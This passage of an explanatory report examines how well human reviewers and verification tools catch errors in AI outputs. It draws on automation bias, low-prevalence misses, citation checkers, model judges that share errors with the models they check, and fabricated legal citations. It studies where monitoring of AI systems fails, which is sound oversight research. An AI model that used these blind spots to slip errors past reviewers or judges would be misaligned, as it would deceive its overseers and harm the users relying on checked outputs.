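| Rule | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | A doctor reviews refusals on medical grounds | At most 100 slides per person a day, with a second check of 10% of negatives |
| Volume | 15.4 million in the second half of 2025 | Over 300,000 in two months of 2022 | Up to 100 per screener a day, or 200 with a machine |
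| Staff | About 3,670 moderators, for all tasks | Three doctors handled most of them | At least one screener for every 100 slides a day |
| Time per item | Unclear | 1.2 seconds on average | At least 4.8 minutes on average, or 2.4 with a machine |
| Reversals | 46.2% of complaints | Unclear, but Cigna expected only 5% to appeal | Each laboratory counts its own |

Volume doesn't explain why Cigna's reviews were so much shorter. In an average two months, TikTok received about 17 complaints for every PxDx refusal that Cigna's doctors signed over a two-month period. Nothing stopped Cigna from giving its doctors more claims than they could read, whereas a laboratory that receives more slides than its screeners may examine has to hire more screeners, send slides elsewhere or let patients wait. US laboratories have worked under this limit for more than thirty years, and it is close to Naito's remedy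 of limiting outputs to what reviewers can handle.

Cigna and the laboratories both kept records of their reviewers' work, but Cigna used them to press reviewers to go faster, while the laboratories used them to limit reviewers' speed. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A later ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, describes dashboards from early 2022 listing a "handle time" of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Some medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time, which is slightly shorter than the minimum average of 4.8 minutes for a smear screener.

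Laboratories must record how many slides each person examines and over how many hours, and inspectors check these records. In 2024 inspectors cited one laboratory for having no written policy on keeping them. A software company could easily collect the same data on its reviewers. The records are useful to a regulator only if they include the time spent reviewing, because a log of 400 approvals in a morning could come from one person working fast or from three sharing an account.

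Incentives also affect how reviewers use their time. Screeners paid per slide have a reason to hurry, though the daily limit restricts how much they can gain by it. Companies' willingness to reverse decisions depends a lot on how much they lose by admitting an error. TikTok loses almost nothing when it restores a video, while Cigna had to pay the bill when it reversed a refusal. Online shops had some of the highest reversal rates in Maynard's figures, at 67.1% for Amazon and 93.5% for SHEIN, perhaps because a restored listing can earn them money. A lender's reviewers will probably tend to confirm refusals if they are blamed for loans that go bad but not for turning away good customers.

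The DSA is the only one of these regimes that requires companies to publish how often reviewers reverse a decision. Such a requirement would have made it harder for Cigna to hide a 1.2-second review, but the reversal rate alone can mislead. YouTube's 9.6% rate could reflect good moderation or poor review, and nobody can tell which unless someone else reviews the same cases. The dispute bodies do this, but only for the few users who persist.

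The laboratories' second check is more informative because it covers slides that nobody has complained about. If the illustrative product's 1,000 reviewers read every output, a second reading of a random 10% would take about 100 more reviewers. It would show which reviewers approve everything, if the second readers don't know what the first ones decided.

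## How well do people catch errors in AI outputs?

In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues gave them 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a draft reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained serious errors. One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and another treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI.

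The sample was small and no real patient was at risk. But these reviewers had the right expertise and full authority to change the text. Their task was also easier than real work in one respect, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, compared with 2% of the illustrative product's outputs.

### Trusting the suggestion

Automation bias can begin when a reviewer sees the AI's output before forming their own view. The output becomes the default. Approving it takes one click, while rejecting it requires a reason and often a replacement, so the reviewer looks for signs that the output is acceptable and approves it after finding some. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. A loan officer makes the first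 kind by refusing a sound applicant because of a bad score, and the second by overlooking a forged payslip because no alarm appeared.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how much wrong advice can mislead experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it, so the results may not carry over exactly to a real one.

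The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers will therefore tend to approve more wrong outputs if the review screen asks for a written reason only when they reject one.

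Nine of the experiments in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks close to their real jobs showed a much weaker bias or none.

People at work also reject much of what AI writes for them. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the replies that an AI drafted for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that software developers may accept AI suggestions easily at first but ultimately keep just 52% of them. Neither figure measures how many errors were in the text or code that people kept.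 The developers' later reversals also suggest a problem with prior review, because a reviewer who approves an output and moves on to the next has no later chance to reconsider.

### Missing errors because they are rare

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images miss far more targets when targets are rare. Many later experiments have replicated this result. Making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

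A leading explanation for why people miss rare targets has two parts. After a long run of images with nothing in them, people stop searching each one sooner, so they never look at some of the targets. They also demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, so they dismiss some that they do look at. Both habits save time and nearly always lead to the right answer, which makes them hard to unlearn. Professionals have them too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is unlikely to be the only cause.

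If the same happens with AI outputs, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose the illustrative product once got 10% of its outputs wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those errors. They would have stopped 400 errors an hour and missed 100. Now that 2% of outputs are wrong, suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They stop 60 an hour and miss 40. Fewer errors reach users than before, but the company pays for the same 167 hours of reading each hour and stops less than a sixth as many errors. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each output and is busy 85% of the time reads 204 outputs in an eight-hour shift, and only about four of them are wrong.

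Most of this evidence comes from visual search, often for a letter T among many Ls. Rare errors could be even harder to catch in text, because a reviewer can't skim a legal answer for a familiar shape and may not know what the error would look like. However, some misses in the laboratory happen because people press the wrong key, and they catch these if they get a chance to correct their last response, so an "undo" button would help with those misses.

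### Attention over a long shift

People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A task that rarely needs more than a routine response doesn't hold people's attention, so their minds wander while they keep giving that response.

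Mind wandering may also explain much of why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T. The target appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets.

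The same people took longer to decide that a display had no target in it, which makes timing records harder to use as evidence of genuine review. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim shows that its doctors were not reading, but a reviewer who averages two minutes may still not be paying attention.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Reading only 18 drafts can't have tired them much, so a team that reads 200 a day could do worse.

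### What a 60% hit rate means

If reviewers catch 60% of the illustrative product's 100 wrong outputs an hour, 40 still reach users. At a 5% false alarm rate, they also hold back 245 correct outputs, so only about one in five of the outputs they hold back is wrong. Medicine has the same problem with rare conditions. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, describes an approved tool that detects 94% of unexpected blood clots in the lungs and wrongly flags 5% of clear scans. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of the scans it flags are clear.

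| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong outputs released per hour | Correct outputs held per hour | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, about the same as Biro's doctors | 5% | 67 | 245 | 12% |
| 60% | 5% | 40 | 245 | 20% |
| 60% | 1% | 40 | 49 | 55% |
| 90% | 5% | 10 | 245 | 27% |

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does with flagged answers. If it withholds them in the general-question version, the share of released answers that are wrong falls from 2% to 0.85%, but 245 users an hour lose a good answer. That might be worthwhile for medical questions but unreasonable for cooking questions.

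In the applicant-scoring version, suppose each score leads to a yes or a no, and reviewers reverse every decision they flag. They correct 60 wrong decisions but make 245 right ones wrong. The lender then makes 285 wrong decisions an hour, nearly three times as many as the software made alone. With a 60% hit rate, reviewers reduce the total only if their false alarm rate is below about 1.2%. Getting a second opinion before each reversal would help, but it would require more reviewers.

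A false alarm rate that low may be out of reach where people disagree about what counts as an error, because one reviewer may flag an output that another considers correct. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases from an application built on a language model and disagreed on ten. Their kappa was 0.359, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers chose to include many cases that had failed automated tests, so disagreement might be less common in ordinary traffic.

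### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was for several years the standard source on this question. It combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which counts as small.

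The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team tested both situations with the same design. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

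Few of those experiments used generative AI, so the results could have been out of date. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with only generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The 420 papers they included hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result.

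Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 results, but in the 2026 results they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a possible reason. Its re-analysis of the 2024 studies links explanations to better results when participants also learned whether the decisions were right, and to worse results when they did not. An explanation alone can make a wrong answer more convincing. Lenders can give their reviewers only some of this feedback, because they learn which borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

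Newer evidence also suggests that people do more than copy the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. With a model's help, they improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself. However, they worked out the answers jointly with the model, which probably lets a person contribute more than approving or rejecting a finished output does.

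The illustrative product is right 98% of the time, and few loan officers would match that alone. Given these results, a reviewer who can overrule any of its decisions will probably make decisions worse on average. But if reviewers reliably caught the few errors that could kill someone, a company might accept many pointless corrections elsewhere.

### Overriding the AI in the wrong places

Much of the case for human oversight in law concerns discrimination, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They did timed addition to show how well they would do a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. In the summer of 2023,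 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they had chosen performed.

A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

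Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic, discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They had slightly favoured women without AI, but favoured men and disadvantaged Italians when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet these overseers often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and were not especially likely to do so when it was unfair. A regulator who counted overrides would have taken them as a sign of good oversight, which is a further reason to doubt that overrides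 in Colorado are evidence of independent judgment.

In interviews, 13 of the participants gave some idea of why. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting clear guidelines, giving decision-makers data on their own performance, and continuously monitoring outcomes. Monitoring seems the most important, since no single reviewer can see a pattern across thousands of applicants.

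### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, an academic who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that results like these undermine oversight laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most people can't provide the oversight the policies require. In his view, the requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person who checks the output. It also shifts blame for failures onto the employee who approved the decision, and away from the vendor that built the system and the officials who bought it.

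Doctors like those in Biro's simulation are responsible for any faulty draft they send, even though the hospital chooses the software and decides how many messages to put in the queue.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

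One reply is that oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice and many users who have spotted false statements by chatbots. But it also describes its authors' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It concludes that oversight should be tested in each use. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, adds that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests find that it fails to prevent harm. This position is closer to a milder version of Green's remedy, without the public vote of confidence, than to a rebuttal of him.

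Another reply is that oversight does more than catch errors. *Better together* connects it with accountability and empathy as well as the correction of bias. For example, an applicant benefits from being able to explain to a person why they missed three payments, and hit rates don't measure that benefit. This is a good argument for review on request, but it does little to justify prior review, where the applicant never meets the reviewer and may not know that there was one.

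Whether Green's charge about blame holds depends on how a law is written. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so a bank can't escape them by blaming a careless employee. California's law on police reports requires each officer to sign that the facts are correct, which is closer to what Green describes. But the officer often witnessed the events and so can check the draft independently.

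Green's point about legitimacy is harder to answer. If a company's reviewers catch a third of its errors, telling customers that "a human checks every answer" will make them less careful even though two-thirds of the errors still reach them. The claim would be less misleading if the company also stated the share of errors its reviewers catch, but few companies have measured it.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

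A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the outputs they review. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that they were a test.

Planted targets can also make people better at the task. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added searches that always contained a target to a run of ordinary ones, and showed participants the target after each added search. In their eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, the hit rate on the ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common.

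Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including pairs of searchers and enforced delays. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the hit rate, and false alarms rose too. The higher hit rate can last for a while after the burst ends. Newly trained US airport screeners remained better at spotting weapons after weapons became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

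However, people improve only at finding the kind of target that is planted. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, 160 people searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was the same letter, they became no better at finding the other one. Reviewers who keep seeing planted errors in drug doses will probably be no quicker to notice an invented court ruling. AI systems make many kinds of errors, which change with each new model, so someone has to keep updating the planted ones.

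Planted errors also add to reviewers' reading. Becker and colleagues planted one search for every three to five ordinary ones. With one planted output for every five ordinary ones, the illustrative product's reviewers would read 1,000 extra outputs an hour, and the company would need about 200 employees on top of the 1,000. In return, each reviewer would see about 170 planted errors in five shifts, enough for the company to estimate the share that reviewer catches to within roughly seven percentage points. Over the same period, each reviewer would see about 17 real errors, and a second reading of 10% of their work would cover only one or two of them.

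### More time, independent judgment and rotation

Workload limits such as the cap on smear slides prevent the kind of haste seen at Cigna, but extra time seems less likely to help people who already have enough. Searchers miss targets more often when targets are rare, and neither forcing them to wait before answering nor using an eye tracker to show them where they had yet to look has removed this effect. The effect disappeared when other researchers asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether there was one, but it returned when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target.

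Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's has better support, at least against automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The method suits applicant scoring because the software can hide the score until the loan officer has entered a decision. The record would also help to show independent review in Colorado. But the officer must work through the whole file, and at ten minutes per file the illustrative product would need about 5,000 reviewers.

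The method makes even less sense for written answers. The reviewer would have to write a reply before reading the AI's, and the Dutch doctors took about as long to write a reply as to edit a draft, so a company paying for both could leave out the AI. A cheaper option is for the reviewer to list the two or three facts that a good answer must contain, then check the draft for them. This might have helped with the child's diabetic emergency, where the draft was dangerous because of what it left out, but it would need testing.

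Rotating reviewers between tasks is common sense, but there is little direct evidence about it from AI review. Around 2015, US airport screeners checked X-rays for 30 minutes at a time, with roughly an hour of other duties in between, and their agency was still trying to find out how long they could sustain the task. On that schedule, the illustrative product would need about 3,000 reviewers instead of 1,000, and useful work for the other two-thirds of their time. They could answer complaints, which would show them some of the errors they had missed.

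## What do verification tools check, and how accurate are they?

A verification tool applies the same test to every output, so it doesn't miss rare errors through fatigue or inattention, as people can. But it can find only the kinds of error it tests for.

Suppose a tenant asks the general-question version whether a landlord can deduct the cost of repainting from a deposit. The product answers that landlords can't charge for ordinary wear and tear, and that the state's highest court confirmed this in *Harper v. Lyle* in 2014. It adds that section 12 of the state's Deposit Act lets a tenant claim twice the deposit if the landlord wrongly keeps it. (The answer, the case and the act are all invented.)

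The rule about wear and tear is right, but *Harper v. Lyle* does not exist. Section 12 exists, but it only sets a 30-day deadline for landlords to return a deposit and doesn't mention doubling. The answer also leaves out that the 30 days start when the tenant sends a forwarding address in writing.

### Looking up the citation

A lookup tool extracts each citation from the text, searches for it in one or more databases, and compares details such as the name and date. It reports a match, a mismatch or no record. In the tenant's answer, it would flag *Harper v. Lyle* because it would find no record of the case, but it would pass section 12. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a framework that separates checking whether a source exists from checking whether it supports the claim. A lookup tool checks only whether the source exists.

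Citations are difficult to check automatically. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents, of which 33 were faulty. RefChecker found 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. The tools misread references in PDF files, and their databases had gaps and incomplete records.

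Such false alarms can far outnumber the real errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a fabrication rate of 17% in surveys of language-model research. When the researchers checked the source files of 50 surveys, they found a rate of about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original 17% came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the citations.

*AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports far fewer false alarms, under five in 1,212 references, although it evaluates its own method. The method checked a thesis with 916 references in 90 minutes, or about six seconds each.

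Lookup is better for estimating how common false citations are than for judging any single citation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that 146,932 false ones appeared in 2025. Badalova and Mayr explain that the audit measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since before language models were widely used. Subtracting the earlier share removes most ordinary false alarms from the total, but it can't show which references are false, so a product can't use this method to decide whether to hold an answer.

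The databases may also become less reliable. Haber warns in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that invented precedents could spread from lawyers' filings into court opinions and case-law databases. If the invented case *Harper v. Lyle* were ever added to a database, a lookup would wrongly confirm it as real.

### Comparing the claim with the source

A more thorough tool retrieves the source's text, finds the relevant passage and uses a language model to decide whether it supports the claim. Given the text of section 12, this tool should flag the doubled deposit. It fails when it can't get the text, picks the wrong passage or misinterprets what the passage says.

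*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested verification tools on legal writing. The researchers inserted errors into half of 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, then added 300 statements by language models about what courts had decided. The models tested could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt.

With these tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, up from 58.2% without them. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, because free legal databases often lack page numbers. Only 40.8% of its flags were right, even though about a quarter of the citations in the dataset were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right.

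Many false alarms came from real cases that the main free database, CourtListener, doesn't hold. Of the 132 such citations in the test, GPT-5 flagged a quarter and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds, apparently because weaker models treat a missing record as proof of fabrication.

GPT-5 also took an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. More than a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues examined happened because GPT-5 ran out of steps. The longest brief they collected had over 1,000 citations.

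### Asking a model for its opinion

Some tools give the output to a second model, which acts as a judge and returns a verdict or a score. This needs no database and works on any text, but the judge relies only on its training. It might flag *Harper v. Lyle* as unfamiliar, but it would probably pass the doubled deposit because many US states have a similar penalty.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well 12 models could judge from memory whether references were genuine. Most of the 1,119 references were to machine-learning papers. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many false references but wrongly flagged 70.2% of the genuine ones. Most of the models took between one and ten seconds per reference.

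These false alarm rates are unstable. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, because the model tended to flag whatever it did not recognise. Rewording the instructions changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. On the same references, Opus 4.7's rate was 7.2% in May and 15.4% in September, apparently because the hosted service had changed. A company that tests its judge only once could be wrong about the judge's accuracy within months.

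A tool can also ask the original model the same question several times and compare the answers. Invented details often vary, so one answer might cite *Harper v. Lyle* and the next a different case, and the tool would flag both. But the model might double the deposit every time, and the tool would miss the error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about checks that compare two models, which find no contradiction when both models make the same consistent error. Neither HALLMARK nor Liu and colleagues measured how well comparing repeated answers works. The repeats can run at the same time, so they add more computing than delay.

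### Rules and proofs

Software can test an output when someone can say exactly what a correct one looks like. It can run generated code against tests, recalculate a loan applicant's debt-to-income ratio, or reject a citation dated next year. Such checks usually run almost instantly. In HALLMARK, a few simple checks of formats, dates and authors' names added about five percentage points to the share of false references caught.

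*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using formal proof, in which a computer checks every step of an argument, in law. Someone first translates a statute into a formal language. A language model then proposes an argument, and a program rejects it unless it follows from the translated text. If section 12 were translated this way, the program would reject the doubled deposit because no rule leads to it. It might also find the omission, since it couldn't derive the 30-day deadline without information about the forwarding address.

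But the proof is only as reliable as the translation. If the translator left out the forwarding address, the program would prove the wrong deadline. *Closing the Loop* also observes that most statements mathematicians try to settle can be proved or disproved, but lawyers can argue either side of whether scuffed paint after six years is "ordinary" wear, and no proof can settle it.

### Why most flags are false alarms

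Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of false citations, which happens to match the illustrative product's error rate. The last column of the table shows how many of each tool's flags would be right if 2% of citations were false. Liu and colleagues did not report false alarm rates (wrong flags per 100 correct citations), so the table gives estimates based on the other figures.

| Tool | Text tested | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right if 2% of citations are false |
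|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the article's identifier (DOI) only (Kim and colleagues) | Machine-learning references | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| RefChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | References in three scholarly documents | 97% | 51% | 4% |
| HalluCiteChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | The same | 55% | 28% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory (Kim and colleagues) | Machine-learning references | 48% | 5% | 16% |
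| Opus 4.7 from memory (Kim and colleagues) | The same | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases (Kim and colleagues) | The same | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Lookup program, then Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases (Kim and colleagues) | The same | 99% | 4% | 35% |
| GPT-5 with search (Liu and colleagues) | Legal excerpts | 84% | About 40% | About 4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (Liu and colleagues) | The same | 63% | About 6% | About 17% |

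Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised its hit rate, but it tended to flag a reference if even one database had no record of it. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when it is missing from every database or contradicts a record, and sending the rest to a person. Their best result came from a lookup program that settled the clear cases itself and passed the unclear ones to a model. They built that program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit. Current models, which are newer than those tested, may do better.

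If each of the illustrative product's outputs contained one citation, and the 2% of outputs that are wrong were the ones with a false citation, the best combination would flag about 280 outputs an hour, 99 of them wrong. RefChecker would flag about 2,580, more than half of all outputs, and 97 of them would be wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person still has to check every flag, so the false alarm rate largely determines whether a tool is usable.

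Most of the false references in HALLMARK are also artificial. People disagree about what should count as a fabricated reference, and changing the definition changes which tool ranks first. For example, if a real paper is cited with the wrong conference name, one journal might call the reference fabricated and another might call it sloppy.

### Omissions and questions of judgment

Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that checking an output can't reveal what it leaves out, because nothing in the text points to what is missing. The only way to find a missing precedent is to redo the research. A New York judge has named the tendency to ignore controlling appeal decisions as a major problem with AI-written filings.

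A checklist can catch omissions that someone has foreseen, so Williams slightly overstates the case. For example, the product could hold back any answer about deposits that doesn't mention a forwarding address. But a product that answers questions on every subject would need an enormous number of checklists.

The applicant-scoring version has a different problem, because a score comes with no sources to check. A tool can compare an applicant's stated salary with payroll records and redo the arithmetic, but it can't look up whether 640 is the right score for this applicant, because the score is a prediction. A second model could score the same file, but if the two disagreed, the lender would know only that at least one was wrong.

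### When misses multiply

Suppose a tool misses 40% of wrong outputs and a human reviewer misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer misses 30% of the 40% that got past the tool, so 12% get past both. The illustrative product produces 100 wrong outputs an hour, so 12 an hour would reach users.

This calculation fails if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the tool. For miss rates $a$ and $b$, the share that gets past both is

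$$ab+r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of misses, and is zero if they are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, about 23% of the errors get through instead of 12%. In the worst case, the tool misses every error that the reviewer misses. Then 30% get through, and the tool has added nothing to the reviewer's work except false alarms.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one from the same developer as the model it checks may therefore help less than the strong judge's accuracy suggests.

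Using a different kind of model as a judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with "decision models", which can also grade text against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model tested, and using one kind to back up the other brought only small gains. The errors still overlapped when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier model. Some of the overlap may have come from unclear criteria or disagreement among human graders, and the researchers couldn't tell these causes apart.

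The model that wrote a text is probably its least independent checker. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites evidence that model judges prefer text they wrote themselves. Checks that draw on different evidence should make fewer of the same errors. A lookup depends on a database and a model judge depends on its training, so a false case that sounds familiar to the judge can still fail the lookup. A human reviewer brings different knowledge, but loses some of that advantage if they see a "verified" label before they start reading.

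### Fabricated cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, mostly false citations. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

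New cases seem to be declining. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, but part of the decline may reflect a delay in finding cases. Subtracting these 1,390 cases from the database's total leaves 944 from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, about 25% of the older cases were added late, and the counts for recent quarters may grow too.

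Models had not improved steadily before this year either. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The best version from mid-2024 invented 1.23% of its citations, while GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database can't show how common false citations are, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. It covers decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

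Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its errors, whichever tool produced them. Under a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing must carefully review it, independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, and certify by signing that they have done so. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advises lawyers to match their checking to the tool and the task, and accepts less checking where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for trust. Williams objects that lawyers have almost no task-specific error rates on which to base that judgment.

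Penalties can be severe. In June 2026, a US federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, according to Vaquill. The European Court of Human Rights has banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of citation mistakes (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026).

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing they had researched with ChatGPT. Charlotin's entry lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. A lookup in a good database should have flagged the ten fabrications, but finding the other eight problems could have required a person or a tool to read the rulings.

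When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. A tool that compared the filing with those copies might have found every claim well supported. A comparison tool therefore has to get its source text independently of the model or user it is checking.

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which citation lookup would have helped even less. The brief contained seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings it cited or misrepresented them. A clerk had found other false quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct those, filed the result without reading it, and had to pay $1,000.

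### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

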